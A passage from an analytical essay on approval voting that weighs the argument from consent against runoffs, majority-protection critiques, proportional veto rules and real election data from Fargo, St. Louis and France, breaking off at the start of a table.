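A runoff is the simplest addition because voters need to make only one more comparison. St. Louis uses one with approval ballots. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) notes that STAR's runoff prevents a Condorcet loser from ever winning, which approval voting cannot guarantee. Wolk and colleagues found that a runoff between the top two reduced the gain from strategy under approval voting from 10 to 3 per cent. But Ebadian, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, proved that a majority runoff makes the worst possible loss larger than under plain approval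 voting. The runoff ignores strength of feeling, so a small majority that hardly cares can overrule a minority that cares a great deal. They suggest choosing the winner at random, with each finalist's probability of winning equal to the share of voters who prefer that finalist.

A runoff can also make voters less willing to mark a second choice. *Approval Voting is better without runoffs* (2023) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 45 rank A over B over C, 20 rank B over C over A, and 35 rank C over B over A. Suppose A's and B's supporters mark only their favourites. Under plain approval voting, C's supporters have a strong reason to mark B too, because otherwise A, their last choice, wins. If they do, B beats A by 55 marks to 45. With a runoff, they can safely leave B blank. A and C advance with 45 and 35 marks, and C wins the runoff by 55 to 45, although 65 voters prefer B to C.

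## Should the most widely accepted candidate win?

Suppose that every voter marks exactly the candidates she consents to be governed by. Any voter who doesn't mark the winner will then be governed without her consent. The argument for Premise 5, that the candidate with the most marks should win, is that this leaves the fewest such voters. In the electorate of 51 and 49, if everyone consents to their top two, A would govern 49 people without their consent, and B would govern none without their consent.

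This argument is based only on how many people refuse. It leaves out what the people who consent would have preferred, how enthusiastic people are about the winner, and whether those who refuse are scattered or united.

### When the majority's favourite loses

A is the majority favourite in that electorate but wins only if at least 50 of A's 51 supporters leave B blank. With a larger majority, A could win even if more supporters also marked B. The table assumes that everyone who does not rank A first marks B and leaves A blank.

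| Voters out of 100 who rank A first | How many of them must leave B blank for A to win |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 (98%) |
| 60 | 41 (68%) |
| 75 | 26 (35%) |
| 90 | 11 (12%) |

FairVote objects in *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* that the top choice of well over half the voters could lose to someone with almost no first-choice support. In *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice*, it adds that advocates call such results fair, "but it remains to be seen what voters would say". A supporter of approval voting, writing for Cato Unbound (2016), concedes that majority rule has a "longstanding and visceral appeal".

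Instant-runoff voting, which FairVote prefers, protects majorities even when they have no single favourite. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) calculated how large a group of voters must be to guarantee that one of its preferred candidates wins, when all its members rank the same set of candidates above the rest. Under instant-runoff voting, more than half the voters are enough. Under choose-one voting, a group that prefers a set of three candidates needs more than 75 per cent, because its votes may split three ways. Under approval voting, no share is large enough if the group's members also approve candidates outside the set.

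May's theorem singles out majority rule for elections with two candidates. It seems to support FairVote, since A would have beaten B if C had not run, but it does not cover elections with three candidates. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) applied May's conditions to ballots on which each voter names one option, and arrived at choose-one voting. Vorsatz assumed that each voter's preferences divide the candidates into two classes, and arrived at approval voting. The conditions therefore lead to different rules depending on what voters report.

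The Center for Election Science, an American group that promotes approval voting, argues in *What is Approval Voting?* that the rule elects the candidate with the broadest support and that dividing the electorate is a losing strategy. It answers the objection about majorities by saying that a majority that insists on its favourite can elect that candidate by marking nobody else, and that a majority that does not bother must be nearly indifferent.

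This is a reasonable defence of approval voting as a voting system, although in a close race almost the whole majority has to act together. It does not help the argument from consent, because the 51 can elect A only by leaving out consent that their ballots should record.

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give a similar example, in which 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. They think the right choice depends on what the group is choosing. If A, B and C are presidential candidates, A has a strong claim, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge B's initiatives. If they are meeting times, B is better, because most people could presumably attend, while A would leave the hall half empty. If they are peace terms in an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence.

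The rankings alone don't establish the claim about the president, because they don't show whether people who prefer A would resist everything B did or be content with B. Approval ballots help distinguish these cases. If all 60 of A's supporters would resist B and leave B blank, A wins by 60 marks to 40. If all 60 accept B and mark both candidates, B wins by 100 to 60. This is an advantage of counting consent. But the 60 lose A by accepting B, whereas someone who would accept either of two job offers can still take the better one.

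The most widely accepted candidate can lose a two-way vote, as happened in St. Louis, which uses approval ballots to choose two finalists. In the 2021 race for alderman in Ward 17, 69 per cent of voters marked the leader and 46 per cent marked the runner-up, who then won the runoff. At least 15 per cent must have marked both, and their ballots did not record which of the two they preferred. FairVote concludes that approval voting could not identify the winner of a direct contest. But turnout was 30 per cent higher in the city's general election than in the first round, so some runoff voters had not voted in the first round.

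### Bland and little-known winners

A candidate who takes no clear positions may be easy to accept. In *Going from Theory to Practice*, Brams and Fishburn describe the fear that approval voting will elect uninspiring people "because they offend the fewest voters". They reply that in practice voters seldom have to choose between a compromise candidate and one whom some voters love and others detest. They do not claim that the compromise candidate is always better.

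One study examined 16 elections with three or more candidates in four scientific and engineering societies. In each, it separated voters who marked few names from voters who marked many. If approval voting favoured bland candidates, its winners should do best among voters who marked many names, whose support is presumably more lukewarm. In 12 of the 16 elections, the winner led in both groups. In the other four, the winner did better among voters who marked few names.

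In one of those four, the Mathematical Association of America's 1987 election, 79 per cent of the 3,924 voters marked only one name. The winner had 28 per cent more of these ballots than the closest rival, narrowly led among voters who marked two names, and trailed several candidates among those who marked three or four.

In theory, a candidate can win without leading among either the voters who mark few names or those who mark many. Suppose the first group gives X 50 marks, Z 45 and Y 10, while the second gives Y 50, Z 45 and X 10. Z wins with 90 marks to 60 each for X and Y. Brams and Fishburn found no such winner in the 16 elections.

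The evidence from learned societies is reassuring, but it is hard to extend to politics. Candidates for society offices are often distinguished members of their profession who run polite campaigns, so few of them offend anybody. If four in five voters approve only one candidate, as in the 1987 election, approvals for second choices are unlikely to put a bland candidate ahead of a popular one.

Electing the most widely accepted candidate can also keep out extremists. The main example in *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?* (Brams and Fishburn, 1988) is an extremist who has the largest group of supporters but is "anathema to the majority". Brams and Fishburn write that if centrist voters approve both of the moderate candidates and so keep the extremist out, the "proverbial will of the majority" prevails. An advocate who accepts premise 1 cannot describe the result that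 way, but could say that most voters had refused the extremist.

Little-known candidates raise a different problem because voters may not object to someone they have never heard of. Suppose 100 voters all know X, and 55 like X while 45 object. Only 30 know Y, of whom 20 like Y and 10 object.

| Ballot | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters mark the candidates they like | 55 | 20 | X |
| Voters cross out the candidates they object to | 55 not crossed out | 90 not crossed out | Y |

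Crossing names out has the same effect on the count as marking the rest, but Brams and Fishburn think there is "almost surely a difference" psychologically. In this example the difference decides the election, because the 70 people who have never heard of Y would neither mark Y nor cross Y out. The argument from consent gives a good reason to use marks, since doing nothing is weak evidence of consent. But requiring marks disadvantages obscure candidates, unless voters mark everyone they do not object to.

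Approval voting may also change how candidates campaign. Brams and Fishburn expect less negative campaigning, because a candidate who attacks a rival risks losing approvals from that rival's supporters. FairVote expects more negative campaigning in a race between a left-wing, a right-wing and a centrist candidate. If all voters answered honestly, the centrist would probably win, so the other two have reason to demonize the centrist and discourage their own supporters from approving a second candidate. The two predictions are compatible, because a candidate gains both by being polite to voters whose approval he hopes to share with a rival and by attacking a rival whom his own supporters might also approve. If the attacks succeed, being inoffensive will not be enough to win.

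### A minimum level of approval

The candidate with the most marks may still have marks from only about a third of the voters, as when each voter accepts only one candidate and the vote splits 34, 33 and 33. One remedy is to require a minimum, such as marks from more than half the voters.

In 2016 the Independent Party of Oregon held an online approval vote and planned to offer the winner its place on the November presidential ballot if more than half the voters approved. Of the 1,549 people who voted, 488 (about 31 per cent) approved of Bernie Sanders, about 30 per cent of Donald Trump and 24 per cent of Hillary Clinton, and no candidate came near a majority. FairVote attributes this to voters withholding approval from candidates they could have supported. If voters marked their ballots honestly, the vote usefully showed the party that no candidate had the consent of most of its voters.

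A party can leave its ballot line empty, but a city must have a mayor, so any minimum level of approval requires a second rule for what happens when no candidate reaches it. That rule affects how people vote. If the current mayor stays in office until a successor qualifies, the mayor's supporters can keep him there by approving nobody. If officials hold a new election with a new slate, voters who hope for better candidates have a reason to approve none of the current ones. A runoff between the top two always produces a winner, but the winner no longer has to reach the minimum.

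It is also hard to justify any particular minimum. A minimum of half can leave nearly half the voters with a winner they did not approve, even if they are united against that winner. In the electorate of 51 and 49, if everyone marks only a favourite, A passes with 51 marks although the other 49 all rank A last. Requiring a mark from everyone would let any one voter keep the office empty.

### Moulin's proportional veto

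In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed protecting such minorities by letting a group of voters strike out a share of the candidates roughly equal to its share of the electorate. Ianovski and Kondratev set out the details of the method, which needs only rankings. With *m* candidates and *n* voters, a group of *k* voters can veto a number of candidates equal to the largest whole number below *m* × *k* / *n*.

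A group can block a candidate if all its members prefer every candidate in some set to that one, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everyone outside the set. The candidates that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that this core always contains at least one candidate.

In the electorate of 51 and 49, the calculation gives 1.53 for the larger group and 1.47 for the smaller, so each has one veto. The 51 veto C and the 49 veto A, which leaves B. Moulin's principle therefore selects B without any information about whom voters accept. In Ianovski and Kondratev's electorate of 60 and 40, it also selects the candidate whom nobody ranks last.

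Another of their examples, with the candidates renamed, illustrates vetoes by larger groups. It has four voters and five candidates, so *k* voters have exactly *k* vetoes.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R, S, T |
| 2 | Q, P, R, S, T |
| 3 | S, Q, P, R, T |
| 4 | T, R, S, P, Q |

Voter 1 alone can block T, and voter 4 alone can block Q. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer P, Q and R to S, and their two vetoes cover S and T, so they block S. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer P and Q to R, and their three vetoes cover R, S and T, so they block R. Only P remains, although three of the four voters would rather have somebody else.

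Kondratev and Nesterov found that voting rules that give majorities more power usually also make it easier for a group to keep out the candidates it likes least. The proportional veto is one of three exceptions, along with Borda's points and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda's points. These three give majorities relatively little power but groups a strong veto. Kondratev and Nesterov do not say which combination is best.

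Moulin's principle has a drawback that matters in politics, where parties choose how many candidates to run. Suppose two candidates much like A join the race, and the 51 rank A, A2, A3, B, C while the 49 rank them in reverse. Each group now has two vetoes. The 51 strike out B and C, and the 49 strike out A and A2, leaving A3. The majority has replaced B as the winner with one of its own candidates, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. If voters mark everyone they consent to, the new candidates cannot take any marks away from B.

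The principle also does not distinguish a voter's least favourite candidate from one she finds unacceptable. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, illustrate this with four candidates and three voters. Voter 1 approves of B and C, voter 2 of B and D, and voter 3 of C and D. If officials break the ties arbitrarily to make full rankings, voter 1 may end up with D last, voter 2 with C last and voter 3 with B last. Each voter then vetoes her last-ranked candidate, which leaves only A, whom nobody approves of.

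Halpern and colleagues therefore designed a version for approval ballots that protects groups whose members each mark many names, even if they do not mark the same ones. Simple approval voting can treat such groups badly. Suppose 100 voters choose among 11 candidates. Thirty-five voters mark only A, and the other 65 each mark five of the remaining ten, spreading their marks evenly. Each of those ten candidates gets 32 or 33 marks, so A wins with 35, even though the other 65 voters each accepted nearly half the field and none of them marked A.

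Approval voting can elect a candidate whom no member of a group approves, even if each member approves at least a fraction *s* of the candidates. Such a group can include up to about 1/(1 + *s*) of the electorate. Halpern and colleagues proved that no voting rule can guarantee a limit below 1 − *s*. If each member approves half the candidates, the limit is two-thirds of the electorate under approval voting and half under the best possible rule.

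They found one rule that achieves the best limit for every value of *s* by giving more weight to the marks of voters who mark more names. A simpler rule of this kind weights each mark by the share of names the voter marked. In the example, each of A's marks would count 1/11 and every other mark 5/11, so A would have about 3 points and every rival more than 14.

Halpern and colleagues hope that such weights would encourage people to support more options. This is also a disadvantage if marks are meant to record consent, because a voter could strengthen her favourite by adding marks for candidates who have no chance of winning, even if she would not consent to them.

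### Reasons to refuse collective consent

Moulin's principle and approval voting are both ways to choose a winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead ask which options a society should consent to. Any number of options may pass, including all or none, and somebody else later chooses among those that do. Their examples include laws, medical treatments and the answers of AI systems. As in Brams and Sanver's model, each voter ranks the options and also separates the acceptable ones from the unacceptable ones.

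Dong and colleagues identify three grounds for refusing consent to an option:

- Too few people consent to it.
- It would impose a disproportionate cost on a united minority.
- A decisively better option is available. The clearest case is when everyone approves of some other option and not everyone approves of this one.

The natural way to apply the first ground is to pass every option that reaches a fixed number of approvals. Dong and colleagues proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions.

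1. The verdict on an option depends only on who marks that option.
2. Exchanging two voters' opinions changes nothing.
3. Two options that every voter values equally get the same verdict.
4. If a voter lowers her line just far enough to include an option, that option does not lose society's consent.

The proof begins with elections in which all voters have the same preferences, the first *x* voters mark everything, and the rest mark nothing. Take the smallest *x* for which some option passes, and call that option O. Now consider any other election in which at least *x* voters mark O. Erase marks for O until exactly *x* remain, and reorder the voters so that those *x* come first. By the first two conditions, O must pass, as it did before. Putting the erased marks back cannot make O fail, so O also passes in the original election.

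If fewer than *x* voters mark O, reordering the voters gives one of the elections in which nothing passed, so O fails. By the third condition, the same threshold applies to every other option.

A fixed number of marks was also the way to avoid Maniquet and Mongin's dictator. The theorem does not determine that number, which Dong and colleagues think could be 90 per cent in some settings and 40 per cent in others.

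The theorem counts against premise 5. If society consents to each candidate separately, the verdict on B cannot depend on how many people marked A. Under approval voting it does, since the same 49 marks could win one election and lose another. Electing the candidate with the most marks is a way to choose a winner, but it does not by itself show that society has consented to that candidate.

### Two ways to protect a united minority

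A fixed number treats 49 scattered objections and 49 united ones alike. To enforce the second ground, Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's principle into what they call the Disapproval Veto Core. A group of voters blocks an option if two things are true:

- No member of the group marks the option.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the electorate.

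The core is the set of options that no group blocks. The main change from Moulin is the condition that voters cannot help block an option they have approved. The core guarantees that a united group can keep out a share of the options as large as its share of the electorate, whatever everyone else does.

The Disapproval Veto Core can pass options that almost nobody approves. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core prevents this by dividing the size of an opposing group by the number of people who approve the option, instead of by the whole electorate. If 40 people oppose an option and 60 approve it, the opponents' strength is 40/60 instead of 40/100. If more people leave an option blank than approve it, their strength is greater than 1, and they block it even if they agree on nothing else. Every option in this core therefore has approval from at least half the voters.

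For the third ground, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. For each option in a pair, they count the voters who mark it but not the other, plus those who mark neither but prefer it. An option passes if it wins or ties against every other option, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. The electorate of 51 and 49 shows how the tests differ.

| Test | Everyone marks their top two | Everyone marks only a favourite |
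|---|---|---|
| Most marks | B | A |
| Marks from at least half the voters | A and B | A |
| Disapproval Veto Core | B | B |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | B | Nobody |
| Pairwise comparison | B | A |

When everyone marks two names, the 49 voters who leave A blank all prefer B and C to A. B and C make up two-thirds of the candidates, more than the 51 per cent needed, so these voters block A. The other 51 voters block C in the same way, and nobody can block B.

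When everyone marks only a favourite, the Disapproval Veto Core still passes B, whom nobody has approved. The 51 voters who prefer A to B agree on only one better candidate out of three, which is too few for a group of that size to veto B. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core passes nobody, which seems to describe the electorate more accurately, since 49 people refuse A, 51 refuse C, and all 100 refuse B.

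When everyone marks two names, pairwise comparison selects B because it ignores the preferences of voters who mark both A and B. Fifty-one voters prefer A to B, but none of them counts for A, while the 49 who mark B but not A count for B. The test therefore assumes premise 4, that the ranking among acceptable candidates is not needed, so it cannot independently support that premise.

Measuring opponents against an option's supporters can also prevent new opponents from helping the option win. Suppose that 66 of 100 voters mark A, and that the other 34 rank A last of three and leave A blank. A fails under both cores, because 34 per cent is just over the third needed to block it. Then three more people join, who also leave A blank but rank A second. The original 34 are now only 33 per cent of the electorate, so they can no longer block A under the Disapproval Veto Core, even though all three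 new voters oppose A. A still fails under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because there are still 34 opponents to 66 supporters.

A drawback of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core is that it gives minorities a very strong veto when there are few options. With three candidates, 26 voters who all rank A last and leave A blank can block A even if the other 74 mark A, since 26/74 is more than a third. A veto that strong could make sense for a review board deciding which treatments to allow, because the board can allow fewer of them. It is much harder to defend for an office that somebody must fill.

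### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their methods on 1,048 cases. Nine came from surveys connected with political elections, mostly in France. The others concerned the allocation of donated kidneys, the behaviour of self-driving cars, and answers written by AI. Of the 1,048 cases, 600 were simulations. The table shows how often two of the methods passed an option that one of the grounds should exclude.

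| Data | Cases | Fixed minimum of half: passed an option that a united minority could block | Disapproval Veto Core: passed an option with marks from under half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political surveys | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AI-written answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulations | 600 | 115 | 347 |

Here "could block" means that a group had enough strength to block a candidate under the Disapproval Veto Core. In the political surveys, that core was far too lenient. The least approved candidate it passed was typically approved by only 4 per cent of voters. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any of the 1,048 cases.

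It did often ignore the third ground. In 175 of the AI cases, at least one answer had everyone's approval, but in 132 of those cases it also passed an answer that somebody had rejected. Applying pairwise comparison to the answers that passed removed all the ones that somebody had rejected.

For elections to office, the nine surveys matter most, and they give little reason to add a minority veto. In them, a minimum of half never passed a candidate whom a united minority could have blocked. But the survey data may conceal such minorities, because many respondents ranked only their favourites. Dong and colleagues had to treat the remaining candidates as tied, which hides any agreement about who is worst. They recommend that future surveys also ask about the least-liked candidates.

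The other datasets are a weaker guide to consent. For kidneys and self-driving cars, the researchers calculated approvals from people's moral priorities or past choices, so nobody marked the options directly. For the AI answers, they counted an answer as approved unless the person flagged it as unacceptable, much like a ballot on which voters cross out names. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone reports truthfully, and leave open how people would vote if they knew that withholding approval could help block a rival.

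Their division of labour suggests an alternative to premise 5, in which consent determines which candidates are eligible and preference chooses among them. Suppose that 80 voters rank A, B, C and mark A and B, while 20 rank C, B, A and mark C and B. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core passes both A and B, because 20 opponents are too few to block a candidate with 80 marks. A majority vote between A and B would then elect A by 80 to 20. Premise 5 elects B, by 100 marks to 80. To defend that result, an advocate has to hold that sparing 20 people a ruler they refuse matters more than giving the other 80 their first choice, when those 80 would consent to either candidate.

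## What voters do with approval ballots in real elections

Those 80 voters might not mark both A and B in an election for a real office. Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, have elected officials with approval ballots. Researchers have also handed out unofficial approval ballots alongside official elections in France and Germany, and learned societies have used the method since the 1980s. The argument from consent depends on voters marking every candidate they accept, and it is most persuasive when more than half of voters mark the winner.

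### Fargo

In 2016 two of Fargo's city commissioners won their seats with 15 and 16 per cent of the vote, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). A city task force recommended approval voting, but the commission took no action, so the group Reform Fargo collected signatures for a ballot measure. Voters adopted it in November 2018 with 63.5 per cent of the vote (30,092 to 17,282). Oxendahl (2025) told the state legislature that the rule covered elections for mayor, city commission and municipal judge, but not for the school or park boards. The candidate with the most approvals won outright, and when two commission seats were open, the top two candidates won.

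Felix Sargent's website approval.vote publishes counts from these elections. Smith's *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV* (2022) gives figures for the 2022 commission race. Reform Fargo's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives figures for the last election under the old rule, which let voters choose up to two people for two seats.

| Election | Seats | Candidates | Ballots | Marks per ballot | Winners' share of ballots | Source |
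|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2018 (old rule) | 2 | 9 | 12,184 | 1.6 | 32.8%, 30.2% | Reform Fargo |
| Commission, 2020 | 2 | 7 | 18,805 | 2.3 | 55.3%, 52.6% | approval.vote |
| Mayor, 2022 | 1 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.6 | 64.6% | approval.vote |
| Commission, 2022 | 2 | 15 | not given | 3.1 | 42.5%, 38.7% | Smith |
| Commission, 2024 | 2 | 7 | 14,781 | 2.2 | 46.3%, 44.5% | approval.vote |

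Three of the seven winners under approval voting were approved by more than half the voters. All seven won larger shares than the 2018 winners, but the candidates were different each time, and the 2020 election was held by mail during the pandemic. The 2022 commission race had the most approvals per ballot and the lowest winning shares, because voters spread their approvals over 15 candidates.

The 2018 figure of 1.6 marks per ballot comes from the Center for Election Science, which campaigned for the change. Its report, *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election*, gives 1.8 marks per ballot for 2020, not 2.3, and puts the winners at 44 and 42 per cent. Those figures imply about 23,600 ballots, nearly 5,000 more than approval.vote counts. The Center may have included people who voted that day but left the commission race blank. If so, its lower percentages are the better measure of consent,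 since those people approved no candidate.

The 2018 measure required officials to divide each candidate's votes by the number of ballots, but the state's system divided them by the number of marks, so its reports understated candidates' support. MPR News' *Vote for everyone you like* (2022) notes that the leading candidate in 2020 officially had 24 per cent, although 55 per cent of voters had marked him.

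Jed Limke, who led Reform Fargo, told MPR News that marking two names means "I would be happy with Becky or Jim". On this absolute reading, a mark means the candidate is good enough. Tim Mahoney, who won the 2022 mayoral race, expected candidates to give voters different advice: "I would probably bet that every candidate says just vote once." Smith takes this quotation from Steven Hill, a campaigner for ranked ballots, who also cites a poll in which 60 per cent of voters in that race marked one name.

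The count supports part of Hill's claim. With an average of 1.59 marks, at least 41 per cent of voters must have marked one name, and more if anyone marked three. But Hill also cites a study in which 24 per cent of voters said they marked one name for fear of hurting their favourite. If both percentages refer to all voters, at least 17 per cent of voters marked one name for another reason, such as habit or a low opinion of everyone else.

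Smith, who favours score voting, replies that marking one name is often the best strategy. In his simplified model, a voter marks about half of the candidates who have a real chance, plus any hopeless ones she prefers to the likely winner. He expected between 1.4 and 1.9 marks per ballot, so he thinks Fargo's voters used the ballot almost optimally. That range is wide enough that it would also fit a city where most people kept their habit of naming one person. If Smith is right, the marks mainly show which of the front-runners people preferred, and Mahoney's 64.6 per cent shows less consent than it appears to.

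### St. Louis

In the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor of St. Louis, Lyda Krewson won with 32 per cent of the vote. The city's voters adopted approval voting in November 2020 by 87,369 to 40,833, or 68 per cent (Ballotpedia, *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*). It applies to a non-partisan March primary for mayor, comptroller, president of the Board of Aldermen and the aldermen. Under the petition, quoted in Electowiki's *STL Approves*, voters "shall select as many candidates as they approve of". The two candidates with the most approvals advance to an ordinary election in April.

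The law tells voters to mark people they approve of, which might encourage them to use the absolute reading. Penn Today's *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections* reports that before the vote, Nagel, who named the Burr dilemma, warned that the city would be back to conventional voting and "narrowly supported winners" if people who liked several candidates marked only one.

| Primary | Candidates | Ballots | Marks per ballot | Single-mark ballots | First finalist | Second finalist |
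|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.6 | At least 44% | Tishaura Jones, 57.0% | Cara Spencer, 46.4% |
| Ward 21, 2021 | 6 | 1,409 | 1.4 | At least 62% | John Muhammad, 59.1% | Laura Keys, 37.6% |
| Mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.4 | 67.2% | Cara Spencer, 68.2% | Tishaura Jones, 33.2% |
| Comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.2 | 79.8% | Donna Baringer, 49.6% | Darlene Green, 48.0% |

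The minimum figures for 2021 are calculated from the averages. Riverfront Times (2021) reported an estimate, based on partial returns, that about 40 per cent of voters in that year's mayoral primary marked more than one name, so about 60 per cent would have marked only one. If that is right, single-mark ballots were more common in 2025, though the field of candidates was different.

*St. Louis, MO Mayor* (approval.vote, 2025) uses individual ballot records, so it shows which names people marked together. About 3,100 voters, or 9 per cent, marked both Spencer and Jones, 7.5 per cent marked neither, and 83.5 per cent marked exactly one of the two. The same calculation gives 82 per cent in *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (approval.vote, 2025).

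This is close to the leader rule, under which everyone marks exactly one of the top two. But the rule assumes a single winner, and these voters were choosing two finalists. A voter who was sure that Spencer would reach the runoff might have done better to use a mark to influence who would face Spencer. The pattern would have been much the same if voters had simply marked their favourite, as they always had, and most had favoured Spencer or Jones.

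Of the voters who marked Michael Butler, 61 per cent also marked Spencer, and only 16 per cent marked Butler alone. By contrast, 61 per cent of those who marked Spencer marked nobody else. Some of the voters who marked both may have preferred Butler but added Spencer because Butler was unlikely to win. Others may have preferred Spencer and added Butler because that carried little risk. A simpler explanation is that they approved of both. The ballots do not show which candidate a voter preferred, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

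Because of the runoff, St. Louis voters also have less reason than Fargo voters to mark a second choice. The St. Louis figures therefore probably overstate how many people would mark only one name if approval voting decided the winner directly.

Jones and Spencer were the finalists both times. In 2021 Jones led the primary by more than ten points and won the runoff by 52 per cent to 48. After four years as mayor, she saw her share of marks fall from 57 per cent to 33 and lost the runoff to Spencer. Center for Election Science's *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election* (2021) called the first election a success because the finalists had broad support. The second is better evidence for a different benefit, the one Riker thought elections offered, which is that voters can remove an official. Voters gave the mayor a clear warning in March and removed her in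 April. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether those who marked Spencer consented to her or only preferred someone other than Jones.

### Bans in North Dakota and Missouri

North Dakota's legislature ended Fargo's use of the method. Representative Ben Koppelman sponsored a ban in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it as "an egregious example of state overreach". Koppelman tried again with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which forbids approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office and cancels any local ordinance that allows them. It passed the House 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it that April.

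Koppelman told MPR News that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. The 2024 commission race does not fit this claim well, since it elected both a conservative, Michelle Turnberg, and a liberal, John Strand. Koppelman also argued that everyone in the state should have the same right to pick one candidate. But a voter with an approval ballot can mark just one name, and a majority in Fargo may well have done so in 2022. Michael Howe, the state's chief election official, supported the ban but testified that Fargo's elections had caused no problems, according to Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota moves closer banning alternative voting methods*.

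In June 2026 Fargo went back to choose-one voting for mayor. Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had warned that with five candidates the city might elect someone with little support. Ground News' *State Sen. Josh Boschee Projected Winner in Fargo Mayoral Election* (2026) gives Boschee 46.7 per cent in unofficial results and the runner-up 27.7 per cent. That is much better than the 2016 results, though nobody can tell how many people who voted for other candidates would also have marked Boschee on an approval ballot.

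The ban raises a question about consent that is separate from how voters mark their ballots. Fargo's voters had expressly chosen approval voting by a large majority, and a legislature elected by the whole state overruled them. Locke held that a community's majority decides how the community will govern itself, but that principle does not settle whether the relevant community here is the city or the state.

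Missouri voters passed a constitutional amendment in November 2024 that bans both approval voting and ranked-choice voting. Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment* explains that the amendment exempts voting methods already in effect for nonpartisan city elections, so St. Louis can keep approval voting but no other city in the state can adopt it. St. Louis is now the only American city that uses the method, and in March 2026 it passed an ordinance to ask voters whether to extend its two-round system to special elections for aldermen.

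### Seattle and California

Smith noted in 2022 that approval voting had won its first two referendums with 64 and 68 per cent of the vote, while four large referendums on instant-runoff voting had averaged 55 per cent. He cautioned that this was too little evidence for a firm conclusion. A month later, Seattle gave its voters a choice between the two methods.

The Seattle ballot had two questions about the city's primaries. The first was whether to change the voting method, and about 51 per cent said yes. The second was which method to adopt if the first passed, and about three-quarters of those who answered chose ranked ballots over approval voting. Voters could answer the second question even if they voted no on the first.

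Sightline Institute, a research group that supports ranked ballots, had argued that Seattle's voters could safely rank a second choice. It had also called approval voting unproven because Fargo and St. Louis had used it only three times, with fewer than 100,000 ballots in all. In the one large vote that offered a choice between the two ballots, most people preferred the ranked one. This result does not refute premise 4, since voters can want to rank candidates even if the rankings are not needed, but it is awkward for an argument that gives so much weight to what people will accept.

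California may provide a much larger test. *California Initiative for Approval Voting* (Winger, 2026) reported on 19 November that supporters of a state initiative had permission to start collecting the 546,651 signatures they need. The measure would let voters mark any number of candidates in primaries other than presidential ones, and would leave general elections unchanged. The two candidates with the most marks would advance, as the top two do now.

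The campaign hopes to put the measure to voters in November 2028. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) points out that the June 2026 primary for governor had 61 candidates and that the two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 per cent. It also says that a candidate with 51 per cent support and 49 per cent opposition would no longer be safe from a rival whom 55 or 60 per cent approve. FairVote treats this possibility as one of the main objections to approval voting, while the campaign advertises it as a benefit. The possibility matters less in California than it would in Fargo, because a candidate with 51 per cent would usually still reach the general election, where voters choose between the two finalists.

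### Ballots beside French and German elections

The economists Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten ran the best-known field experiment on approval voting during the first round of France's 2002 presidential election. They held it at polling stations in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, and Gy-les-Nonains, a village in central France. After voting officially, people could fill in an approval ballot that listed the same 16 candidates. Nearly 2,600 did so, more than three-quarters of those who voted at these stations. They marked 3.15 names on average, and about one in nine marked only one.

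These voters were not typical of France, so Laslier and Van der Straeten used the official results to estimate what a national approval vote would have produced.

| Candidate | Official first round | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac | 19.9% (1st) | 36.7% (1st) |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen | 16.9% (2nd) | 25.1% (3rd) |
| Lionel Jospin | 16.2% (3rd) | 32.9% (2nd) |

Under approval voting, Jospin, the Socialist prime minister, would have replaced Le Pen in the second round. Voters approved an average of 3.15 candidates each, but no candidate came close to approval from half of them. If approval records consent, no candidate in France in April 2002 had the consent of a majority.

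Two weeks later, 82.2 per cent voted for Chirac against Le Pen. Turnout was higher in the second round, but this can't account for most of the difference from his 36.7 per cent approval. Many people could have marked Chirac alongside their favourites without penalty, but didn't. They then voted for him when the alternative was someone they liked less. This is good evidence that voters who marked a candidate meant more than "better than the likely alternative".

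The totals for the two leading candidates support the same conclusion. Before the first round, most people expected Chirac and Jospin to be the finalists. If everyone had followed the leader rule, each voter would have marked exactly one of them, and the two candidates' shares would have added up to 100 per cent. In general, the sum of two candidates' shares is 100, plus the percentage of voters who mark both, minus the percentage who mark neither.

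| Election | First | Second | Sum |
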